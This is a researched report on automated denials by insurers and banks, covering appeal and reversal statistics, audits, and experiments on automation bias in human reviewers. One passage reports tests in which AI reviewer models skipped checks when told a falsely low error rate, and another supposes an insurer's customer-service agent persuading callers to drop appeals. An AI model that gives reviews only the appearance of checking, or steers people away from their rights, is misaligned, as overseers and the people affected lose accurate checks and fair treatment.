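In the benefit-card case, the bank also suspected some of the people who reported theft. Impostors had obtained benefits in other people's names, spent the money, and then reported their own spending as theft to collect it twice. The bank told the court that reopening the denied claims would put "staggering amounts of money" back into criminals' hands, according to ABC7 News, although it admitted that it had also turned down many legitimate cardholders. The bank cited a state auditor's January 2021 estimate of nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent claims.

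The need for speed is a weaker defense of the filter, because the filter ran only after a customer had reported a loss. Denying the claim could prevent a false refund but could not stop the reported withdrawal. A freeze could keep an impostor from spending the remaining benefits. Losses on flagged accounts during the two months when the bank accidentally left them open would give a rough measure of how much the freezes protected. If those losses did not rise, the freezes had probably protected very little. Urgency cannot explain why the bank reversed credits, because it had investigated and paid those claims up to several months earlier.

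The regulators' terms mostly allow a quick first response. Wells Fargo may still block an account completely when it has good reason, and Block owes compensation only for freezes of 14 days or more. The CFPB's order against Bank of America is stricter and forbids any freeze based on a filter alone. But the bureau's finding that the California freezes were unfair covers only the period before March 18, 2021, when the bank began using blocks that customers could lift by proving who they were. The bureau's finding that the bank had failed to investigate extends until the filter was switched off in June. The injunction also allowed blocks based solely on the filter, as long as the bank promptly explained how to remove them.

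Besides the secrecy rules on suspicious-activity reports, banks also have reason to say little because fraudsters could adapt to what they disclose. If Bank of America had announced that it rejected every claim about a PIN withdrawal, impostors would have started disputing other transactions. That is a fair reason to keep the indicators secret, but not to leave the freeze out of the denial letter or tell callers that the state was responsible. A criminal gains little from learning that he must bring identification to a branch.

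The bank's position in the class action raises a harder problem for the filter. *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes* (Perera, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the bank asked the judge to break up the classes because of new evidence of benefit fraud. The bank had earlier argued that the case suffers because legitimate cardholders cannot be told apart from criminals. If the bank still cannot separate them after more than five years of litigation, an indicator that looked only at the type of theft could not have done so in 2020.

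## What appeal statistics and audits say about wrong denials

There is better evidence of how often health insurers are wrong than of how often Bank of America's filter was. Medicare Advantage insurers must tell CMS how many prior authorization requests they deny, how many of those denials patients appeal, and how many they then reverse. Federal inspectors have also had doctors review the files for a random sample of denials. The published figures cover the whole process and don't separate decisions that software influenced from the rest, or patients who dealt with an automated customer-service agent from those who spoke to staff, so they can't show how many errors software caused.

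### Denials and appeals in 2023 and 2024

Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in whole or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of federal data by the health policy research organization KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. In 2023, insurers denied 3.2 million requests, patients appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers reversed 81.7% of those, according to *KFF* (2025), a summary by the American Hospital Association. The reversal rate has been above 80% every year since 2019, when patients appealed 7.5% of denials.

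These averages cover very different companies. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but both issued about 13 denials for every 100 members because Elevance received 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth 1.0. An insurer that requires approval only for care it often doubts will have a high denial rate even if it turns away no more patients than its competitors. Patients appealed 19.9% of CVS's denials and 1.6% of Kaiser's, and the reversal rate ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene.

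KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers claims submitted after treatment under plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplace for people who buy their own insurance. Insurers denied 19% of claims from in-network doctors and hospitals, or about 85 million claims. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3%. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, but its published counts give 63%. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) withholds any count below 10, which may explain the difference.

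The marketplace appeal rate is close to the 0.2% that the *Lokken* plaintiffs allege, so their figure may be about right if it covers ordinary claims filed after treatment.

The lower reversal rate on the marketplaces, about a third compared with about 80% in Medicare Advantage, does not show that marketplace insurers decide more carefully. Only 5% of the reasons marketplace insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate bill or a missed deadline, and 36% fell under "other." A doctor's office can often correct a billing mistake and resubmit the claim, and KFF does not count the claim as denied if the insurer eventually pays it after resubmission.

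### Care after a hospital stay

Margaret's chances depend on how her insurer treats nursing-home care, but CMS's figures do not separate types of care. For *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained that breakdown from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. It requested yearly figures from 2019 to 2022 and reviewed more than 280,000 pages of internal documents.

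In 2019, UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay. That rate rose to 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities grew ninefold between 2019 and 2022. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS each denied requests for care after a hospital stay about three times as often as requests for care in general, and Humana did so more than 16 times as often. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat critically ill patients for extended periods, rose 54% between 2020 and 2022, a period in which the company trained its reviewers on how to handle such requests.

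CVS's denial rate stayed fairly stable, but its prior authorization requests grew by 57.5% while its membership grew by about 40%. At a constant denial rate, that means more denials per member. An insurer's published overall rate can also hide a change in denials of post-hospital care, because those requests are a small part of the total.

These figures are good evidence that the companies' practices changed, but weak evidence of how many denials were wrong, because the Senate staff did not have doctors reread a sample of patients' files. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations acknowledged that no law requires an insurer to approve every type of care at the same rate. A rising denial rate could in principle mean that an insurer had been approving too much before, which was UnitedHealthcare's explanation when its test model produced more denials.

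*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a later report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), covered more insurers. It examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 parent companies it covered had 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed (2026). They denied 12% of the requests, with individual rates from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

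naviHealth processed half of all the requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers reversed 97%. That figure is easy to misread as a verdict on naviHealth alone. The overall 95% includes naviHealth's cases, and if patients appealed everyone's denials at similar rates, insurers must have reversed roughly 92% of the others. Nearly every nursing-home denial that anyone contested fell, whoever had issued it.

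The 97% figure also provides little evidence about nH Predict, because it covers requests to enter a nursing home, while the main dispute over the software is about ending stays that have already begun. UnitedHealth says naviHealth's coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023, more than a year before the month the inspectors examined. If that is true, people made these denials without the algorithm's help.

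The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the reversals indicate some patients were at first refused care they needed, and that they raise concerns about the denials nobody appealed. It recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor, and find out what goes wrong in the first review. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with the office's recommendations on nursing-home admissions. According to KFF, CMS is running a pilot in 2026 to collect figures by plan and type of service, and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

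### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A 95% reversal rate covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't show that 95% of all denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 120 of them, and the insurer reverses 80% of those, or 96. Nobody reexamines the other 880. If every reversal counts as an error and every upheld denial as correct, the insurer wrongly denied between 96 requests (9.6%), if all 880 unappealed denials were correct, and 976 (97.6%), if all 880 were wrong.

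If patients appeal a share *a* of denials and the insurer reverses a share *r* of those appeals, the share of all denials that are wrong lies between *a* × *r* and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*). This range has a width of 1 − *a*, so it narrows only when more people appeal. A higher reversal rate raises both limits equally. With the figures alleged in *Lokken*, an appeal rate of 0.2% and a reversal rate of 90%, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

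| Decisions | Share denied | Denials appealed (*a*) | Appeals reversed (*r*) | Possible share of denials that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2023 | 6.4% | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% to 97.9% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| Medicare Advantage nursing-facility admission, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17.1% to 99.1% |
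| Traditional Medicare prior authorization, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% to 95.4% |
| HealthCare.gov in-network claims, 2024 | 19% | 0.3% | about 34% | 0.1% to 99.8% |

The lower limits are still useful. If reversals are errors, at least one in six of insurers' denials of nursing-home admission in June 2024 were wrong. But the ranges overlap too much to rank the programs, and appeal figures alone do not show whether the true error rate is near the top or the bottom of each range. Doctors may appeal mainly when the evidence is strong, which would make the unappealed denials more likely to be correct. But patients with strong cases may also be too ill to appeal, or may never learn that they can.

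Reversal rates also vary by type of care, and accuracy alone can't easily explain the differences. In the same month of 2024, the same 19 companies reversed 36% of the long-term care hospital denials that patients appealed, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. For inpatient rehabilitation the rate was 43%, ranging from 14% to 86% among insurers, according to AHA. Yet insurers denied long-term hospital care far more often than nursing-home care. CVS refused 80% of requests for long-term hospital care, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. An insurer that refuses most requests and rarely reverses its denials may be applying sound criteria to doubtful requests, or it may be repeating its original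 mistakes on appeal.

*OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) reports that the insurers' trade group gave a pointed response to the 2026 nursing-home findings. Insurers have a fair objection to counting every reversal as an error, because a hospital may send a missing record only after the denial. Both the denial and the reversal would then have been right on the evidence available at the time. KFF gives the same caution about its own figures. If half the reversals in the first example rested on new documents, the lower limit would drop from 9.6% to 4.8%.

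A denial reversed after new documents arrive may still have been wrong when it was made, though. One insurer refused a CT scan for a patient with endometrial cancer, then approved it five weeks later after her provider appealed and sent more information. Doctors working for the inspector general found that the original request had contained enough evidence. In another case, an insurer denied a Botox injection for incontinence for lack of records of earlier treatment, although the request had included them. An insurer could attribute both reversals to better paperwork in its statistics, and only someone who reads the original file can tell whether the evidence was there from the start.

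An upheld denial can be wrong too. In Dolores Millam's case, an outside reviewer agreed with the insurer, but a judge later ordered the insurer to pay. Allowing for such mistakes would raise the upper limit further.

A company can also lower its reversal rate by writing denials that are harder to overturn. In the fall of 2019, Humana changed the templates its reviewers used to explain decisions. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a lead medical director noted that some of the changes would help the company "to uphold a denial on appeal." Better explanations may reflect better decisions, but they may also make the same decision easier to defend. A vendor whose contract rewarded a low reversal rate would have reason to improve the wording first, since that costs less than having a doctor read more files.

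### What a random audit adds

An audit re-examines a random sample of denials, so its result does not depend on who appeals. Suppose an auditor draws 400 denials and qualified reviewers conclude that 60 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 60/400, or 15%. Another sample would give a slightly different rate. The standard error, which measures this variation, is the square root of 0.15 × 0.85 / 400, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 11.5% to 18.5%. This range is 7 points wide, compared with 88 points for appeal data when 12% of denials are appealed. Quadrupling the sample to 1,600 would cut the audit's range in half.

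*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) reports an audit of this kind. The inspector general asked 15 of the largest insurers, which together had nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage members, for a list of every denial they had issued in the first week of June 2019. It drew 250 prior authorization denials from these lists, of which 247 were eligible. Experts in Medicare's rules checked each case, and a doctor in the relevant specialty read the records when the dispute was medical.

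The inspectors estimated that 13.3% of the denials met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 19.3%. Part of the uncertainty comes from how they sampled. To limit paperwork for the insurers with the most denials, they took only 50 cases from the two largest. Each of those cases represented about 104 denials, while each case from the nine smallest represented about 21, so a few judgments about two companies had a large effect on the total.

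The procedure favored the insurers. If the first doctor thought the care was unnecessary and saw no need to consult colleagues, the denial counted as correct. If the doctor thought the care was necessary, a panel of three had to agree before the denial counted as wrong. The 13.3% may therefore be too low. However, denying care that met Medicare's rules was not necessarily illegal. CMS's guidance at the time was unclear about when insurers could add their own criteria, and the inspectors could not tell whether the agency would have allowed some of these denials.

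Unlike appeal statistics, this audit could measure how many wrong denials stayed in place. It found that 13.3% of all denials were wrong. Insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these within three months (2.8% of all denials), leaving the other patients without approval. Insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that anyone had appealed, which suggests that appeals worked well for the people who used them.

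The same 2.8% is less than half the share of prior authorization denials that insurers reversed in 2019, which KFF's figures imply was at least 6%. If fewer than half of the reversed denials were ones the inspectors' doctors considered wrong, many reversals probably depended on new evidence or on an insurer's wish to avoid a dispute. The comparison is loose because the audit covered one week and only some insurers, and the interval for the 2.8% runs up to 5.7%.

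Rereading the files also showed why insurers had erred, which can help them prevent further mistakes. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because its internal criteria allowed one walking aid every five years and the patient already had a cane. Medicare had no such limit. Software or a nurse applying such a rule will refuse everyone in the same position until somebody removes it.

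The inspectors also audited refusals to pay for completed care and estimated that 18.1% of the refused requests met both Medicare's rules and the insurers' own billing rules. Most of those errors in the sample came from reviewers who overlooked something or from badly programmed systems. In one case, a reviewer missed an approval that was already in the file. In another, an insurer refused a $108 claim because software selected the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapist, who then appeared to be outside the network. The insurer investigated and found that the same fault, which providers had no easy way to see, might have affected 163 other payment requests.

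Every file in the 2022 audit was a denial, so the doctors could know what the insurer had decided before they began to read. People who know the outcome may look for reasons to support it, or to reject it if they think their job is to find mistakes. A company could avoid this problem in its own audit with a blind review, in which the auditor removes the decision, the denial letter and any software score, mixes denials with approvals, and asks the reviewer to decide each case afresh. For Margaret, the doctor would see her records up to day 17, without the predicted date, and say whether she still needed daily skilled care. The auditor would then compare that answer with the insurer's.

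A second doctor should also review some of the files independently. If two careful doctors often disagree, part of the apparent error rate reflects difficult cases. The 95% interval does not account for this, because it covers only random variation in which files were sampled and is calculated as if every reviewer's judgment were correct. A larger sample would not correct reviewers' errors.

An audit sample should include approvals, both to keep reviewers blind to the original decision and to find wrong approvals. Suppose software decides 10,000 requests and denies 800, and 15% of the denials, or 120, are wrong. If 3% of the 9,200 approvals are also wrong, there are 276 wrong approvals, which an audit of denials alone would miss. If an insurer approved every request, that audit would have no files to examine and would report no errors. Comparing approvals with denials can also show whether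 the company treated two patients with nearly the same condition differently.

Insurers have reason to look for wrong approvals because those cost them money. CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it approved too many requests the company thought it should deny. The rate of these "Mistake" approvals, as CVS called them, was ten times higher for care after a hospital stay than for hospital admissions, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The test measured the model against the company's own view of which requests to refuse. If the company was already refusing too much nursing-home care, a model that correctly approved that care would have scored badly.

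The HHS Office of Inspector General noted that CMS examines a sample of denials when it audits an insurer but does not calculate what share were inappropriate. In 2015, CMS cited more than half of the contracts it audited for inappropriate denials. This shows that the problem was widespread among the audited insurers, but it does not give patients choosing a plan or employers choosing a vendor an error rate to compare.

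### Why few people appeal, and whether AI is changing it

Many people do not know they have a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of consumers believed they had this right, 51% were unsure and 9% thought they did not. Only 34% of people with marketplace insurance knew of it, compared with 58% of those with Medicare. Among insured adults who reported a problem with their insurance in the past year, only one in ten had filed a formal appeal. Some of those problems were not denials, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many denied patients appeal.

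Not knowing about appeals cannot be the whole explanation, since far more than 11.5% of people with Medicare say they know about them. Patients also have to decide whether an appeal is worth the effort. An appeal before treatment may get the patient that treatment, but an appeal afterward may concern only a modest bill that the doctor's office can correct. Patients can also go without the care or pay for it themselves. Margaret has perhaps a day to act while recovering from surgery. Even patients who win get care late, as the Medicare Rights Center pointed out in its reading of the 2026 findings.

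Few people reach an outside reviewer. HealthCare.gov customers sought external review of at least 5,881 claims in 2024, about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld on a first appeal and about 7 of every 100,000 denied claims. CMS withholds too many small counts for anyone to calculate how often those patients won. A study of external reviews in four states, described by KFF, found that reviewers overturned almost half of the denials they reviewed and 30% of those for certain cancer genetic tests. Insurers should already have reconsidered these denials on internal appeal, so the high reversal rate suggests that some internal appeals catch few wrong denials.

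AI tools that draft appeals could remove some of the work of appealing. KFF reports that companies are rapidly developing tools to help patients and providers appeal, but it gives no figures on how many people use them or how often those appeals succeed. Appeals did not surge nationally in 2024. The share of Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed slipped from 11.7% to 11.5%, and marketplace customers still appealed fewer than 1% of denials. Those figures are too old to show the effect of tools that people adopted in 2025 or 2026.

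A drafting tool can write an appeal from a denial letter and a medical record in minutes, which should help most when the patient has a strong case and little time. It can't help a patient who doesn't know they can appeal, and a well-written letter won't replace a test result the insurer never received. If the draft contains a made-up medical detail, it may damage a good case.

Wider use of appeals would also change what the statistics mean. Suppose appeals rose from 12% to 40% of denials while the reversal rate fell from 80% to 50%. The lower limit on the share of denials that were wrong would rise from 9.6% to 20%, and the upper limit would fall from 97.6% to 80%. The public would know more about the insurer's errors because more people had contested its decisions. The insurer might present the lower reversal rate as proof that its decisions had improved, but these figures would not show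 that.

More appeals would also take more of doctors' time, because in Medicare Advantage a physician must review each appeal about medical necessity, even if the patient produced the letter in minutes. Without more reviewers, each appeal would get less attention, and an insurer would be tempted to have software summarize the letters as well.

An insurer's own customer-service agent could raise the appeal rate by telling every caller about the deadline and offering to file the appeal, or lower it by explaining the denial so persuasively that callers give up. If a vendor earned a fee for each closed case, it would earn more when callers gave up. The insurer's reversal rate would not show which was happening, but a sudden drop in appeals after the agent's launch, with no change in the denials, would be a good reason to audit its conversations.

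### The missing figures for account restrictions

No comparable national figures appear to exist for frozen bank accounts. US banks have no duty like the Medicare insurers' to report how many accounts they restrict, how many customers object and how many accounts they release as a result. The nearest substitutes are customers' public complaints to the CFPB and, in Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service's figures on how often it sides with customers against individual firms. Both leave out customers who never complained, and neither includes a count of all the accounts that banks froze. Without that count, nobody can calculate the appeal rate or set even the wide limits on the error rate that are possible for health insurers. If an ombudsman upheld 40% of complaints about freezes, the share of all freezes that were mistakes could still be far higher or lower.

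The closest thing to an appeal statistic in the regulators' orders concerns Block's refund disputes. In most of them, the customers' banks evidently persisted until Block gave in. Patients, by contrast, appeal only about one in nine Medicare Advantage denials. Banks have staff to pursue such claims, so the difference suggests that the work of appealing discourages many people who might win. However, neither a concession by Block nor a reversal by an insurer proves that the original denial was wrong.

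A bank could audit its freezes much as an insurer can audit its denials, but its auditors would find it harder to tell which decisions were right. A doctor can read Margaret's records and say what care she needed, but Tom's file may not show whether a payment was part of a scam until weeks later, when he reports a loss or the receiving account turns out to belong to a criminal. An auditor could wait 90 days, then check random samples of freezes and of payments the system let through against what had happened by then.

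That would still leave a gap, because a freeze may prevent the fraud that would have shown it was justified. To measure this, the bank could let through a small random sample of the low-value payments its system flags, cover any losses, and count how many of those payments turn out to be fraudulent.

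## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors

An audit can measure how many wrong denials an insurer's reviewers missed, but it rarely shows why. Experiments can help explain this because the researcher knows the right answers, controls what the participants see, and can change one condition at a time. Experiments with insurance claims reviewers are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from doctors, law students, teachers and a few fraud analysts, who mostly worked on test cases where a wrong answer harmed no patient or customer. Some of the newest experiments use advice from large language models, the technology behind most current AI customer-service agents, so the systems they test are more like those agents than nH Predict or PxDx is.

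### How researchers measure automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. People can follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, according to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For example, a physician might sign a wrong denial because the software recommended it, or a bank employee might overlook a stolen account because its risk score is low.

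The usual measure is over-reliance. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines it as how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when the AI was wrong. Under-reliance is how often they disagreed with the AI when it was correct. Researchers need both figures, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would have an over-reliance score of zero.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The radiologists had advice for every reading, so these results do not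 show how well they would have done alone. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a study of 223 health professionals did make that comparison and found that wrong advice brought their accuracy well below its starting level.

Other reported rates are much lower, partly because researchers divide by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumor cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong.

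A single experiment can produce both a low and a high error rate for reviewers, depending on which decisions are counted. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, then showed them a language model's answer with the passages it cited. The physicians could then change their answers, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, or about 3%. But in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, they gave up the right answer 17 times, or 35%. A company could truthfully advertise the 3%, but the 35% is a better indication of whether a reviewer would protect a patient from the software's mistakes.

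### Citations, scores and explanations

When physicians thought at least one cited passage supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. These are small numbers, and Chanda and colleagues did not control how convincing the passages looked, so some of the difference may reflect harder questions rather than the passages. Still, a reviewer might accept a recommendation to end Margaret's coverage because it quotes a real Medicare rule and a real note from her file, even if the note doesn't show what the rule requires.

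Citations worked better in an experiment that more closely resembles claims review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students debt buyers' requests for judgments against people who had not responded in court. Each student checked 12 cases, averaging about 55 pages each, against seven legal requirements. Half of the students also saw a language model's recommendations, with quotes and tables from the file. These students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than the others. They caught most of the model's mistakes but accepted some that unassisted students would have avoided.

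The assisted students gained most on requirements that involved searching many pages for a date, an address or an amount. This somewhat supports the favorable interpretation of UnitedHealthcare's evidence-finding tool, that clinicians saved six to ten minutes by searching less rather than reading less. But the students could check a payment date by opening one page, while deciding whether Margaret still needs daily skilled care takes judgment, and no single page settles it. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can increase it otherwise.

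There is less research on fraud analysts. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) had three professional analysts review past purchases from an online retailer, 500 in each condition. The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it, or send it to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer.

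When the analysts could see the software's risk score, their average time per purchase fell from 79 to 51 seconds. They wrongly declined 12% of legitimate purchases, down from 18.7%, and caught about half of the fraud with or without the score. They also sent 2.2% of purchases to a senior colleague, down from 5.9%. For a legitimate customer, the score would have made a mistaken block less likely, but it would also have reduced the chance of a call about a doubtful payment. The analysts worked without the score first, so practice may account for some of the change.

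Adding an explanation of the score made the analysts more confident and slower, but no better at the task. They did about as well when the explanation contained only irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the purchase's time stamp. In research summarized by *AI Consilium* (2026), explanations written by language models made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors. In *From Text to Trust*, analysis written by a language model did not significantly change participants' accuracy or reliance on the AI.

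### What helps reviewers disagree

*Trusting the Tool* summarizes research finding that people over-rely on a machine's answer less when they must decide before seeing it. A reviewer could read Margaret's records and write down whether she still qualifies before seeing the predicted 17 days. This does not fully solve the problem, since the physicians in the dermatology experiment answered first and still gave up a third of the correct answers that the model contradicted. Staff who take over a conversation from an AI agent might also benefit from reading the customer's own words before the agent's summary, though none of these experiments involved a handoff.

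Hiding where the recommendation came from could also help, especially with denials. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a plainly wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers also had a list of which of the five answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark. When the student deserved an 8, teachers who thought an AI had given the 5 ended up 0.3 points further from the fair mark than those who thought a colleague had, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. When the student deserved a 2, the supposed source of the mark made no significant difference.

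This result is troubling for insurers' reviewers because a wrongful denial is also too harsh, although marking schoolwork differs greatly from judging medical need. The teachers also failed to fully correct a colleague's harsh mark, ending up almost 1.4 points from the fair one on average. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from seeing any earlier decision. A physician hearing an appeal could be influenced by the first physician's denial in the same way, even without any software.

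People catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules. Insurance reviewers have far more training, but if they follow a similar pattern, they will be more likely to notice that a file belongs to another patient than that the software has misapplied a coverage rule.

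More time helps only if reviewers spend it examining the evidence. In the emissions task, people who spent longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Time pressure did not change how often the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* adopted wrong advice, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI's displayed confidence may also affect how carefully people check its output. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high, even though they generally gave its predictions too little weight.

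A specialist quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* warned that reviewers' attention drifts when the model they check is almost always right. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a related effect in tests where the reviewers appear to have been AI models, not people. When the instructions gave the error rate as 3%, although it was 30%, 29 of 40 reviews checked nothing. When the instructions gave the true rate, every review checked something. Every missed error came from a review that had not looked at the relevant line. An insurer that used a second AI system to check the first could therefore face much the same problem as one that relied on people whose attention drifts.

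Planted test errors could show whether reviewers are still paying attention. A supervisor would mix denials known to be wrong into the normal queue, count how many the reviewers caught, and withdraw the rest before any notice went out. Airport security services test X-ray screeners similarly by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags. The method gives a catch rate within days, while appeals can take months. But the planted cases have to resemble the software's real mistakes, or reviewers could do well by catching only obvious errors such as misspelled names.

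Reviewers also need to be free to disagree. Beck and colleagues required some participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and those participants rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A 75-pence bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, perhaps because it was so small. Former naviHealth employees said they risked discipline for missing the company's target, which is a much stronger pressure than either of these. A few seconds of typing changed what people reported, so a threat to their jobs could plausibly change it much more. Testing this would be hard to justify if it meant punishing employees for correct decisions.

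### What a reviewer catches and what it costs

Suppose software issues 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of the wrong denials and mistakenly reverses 2% of the 900 correct ones would fix 30 errors, miss 70, and add 18 mistaken approvals. The table compares this reviewer with three others.

| Reviewer | Wrong denials left | Mistaken approvals | Total mistakes | Agreement with the software |
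|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Catches 30%, wrongly reverses 2% | 70 | 18 | 88 | 95.2% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly reverses 5% | 20 | 45 | 65 | 87.5% |
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |

If nine in ten of the software's denials are correct, a reviewer who approves every denial is right 90% of the time. A reviewer who catches 30% of the wrong denials but also overturns some correct ones is right 91.2% of the time. The two would look almost the same if an insurer reported only its reviewers' accuracy. Agreement with the software is not a much better measure, since a perfect reviewer would agree with nine denials out of ten.

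If *p* is the share of denials that are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 30% of wrongful denials and mistakenly reverses 2% of correct ones reduces the total number of mistakes only when 0.30 × *p* is greater than 0.02 × (1 − *p*), or *p* is above 6.25%. The inspector general's estimate for Medicare Advantage, 13.3%, is well above that. If only 10 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, the reviewer would correct three and create about 20 mistaken approvals. Review could still be worthwhile if a wrongful denial does ten times as much harm as a mistaken approval, which is plausible when the patient is in a nursing home but less so when the dispute is over a small laboratory bill.

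Reviewing 300,000 cases takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, the average reported for Cigna's PxDx denials. A careful review of five minutes per case would take 25,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 12 people. To finish in two months, the company would need about 75 people.

If five-minute reviews catch all 30 wrong denials in the example, reviewing the 1,000 cases takes 83 hours, or almost three hours per corrected denial. At an assumed cost of $100 an hour, each correction costs about $280. That is far less than the bill of almost $40,000 that Dolores Millam's family faced, but more than twice the $108 physical therapy claim in the inspector general's audit. For small claims, auditing a sample and fixing the faulty rule may make more sense than having a physician read every file. A vendor paid per closed case would earn the same fee for a 1.2-second review as for a five-minute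 one, so it would have no financial incentive under its contract to provide the longer review.

Experiments suggest five minutes might be enough for some files and too little for others. The law students had up to ten minutes per case, while research attorneys at the Los Angeles court that handles such requests spend about four. In a random sample of requests, six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, but the court rejected none over the requirements the researchers checked. The court's attorneys were trained and had no AI recommendation to defer to, so automation bias cannot explain the missed defects.

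### When a decision seems fair

A customer can only judge whether a decision seems fair, because the company usually holds the evidence about whether it was right. Researchers often study perceived fairness by describing a decision process to people and asking them to rate it. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about an algorithm that decided loan applications. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a right to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight had any effect. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites this last result as a challenge to common assumptions about adding a person to the process.

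Insurers and banks may therefore gain little goodwill by telling customers that a person reviewed their case. They might gain more by offering an appeal, even one that few customers use. Few Medicare Advantage patients appeal, so the right to appeal could make the system seem fair even though nobody rechecks most denials.

*Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) summarizes research finding that people consider an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker hears it than when someone new does. It also describes a study of social media moderation in which users complained of unclear instructions, unanswered appeals and no access to a person. Cash App's customers and Isabel, whose bank did not reply for days, had similar complaints. A customer-service agent could fairly easily give clear instructions and reply to appeals, which might make customers more satisfied without changing any decisions.

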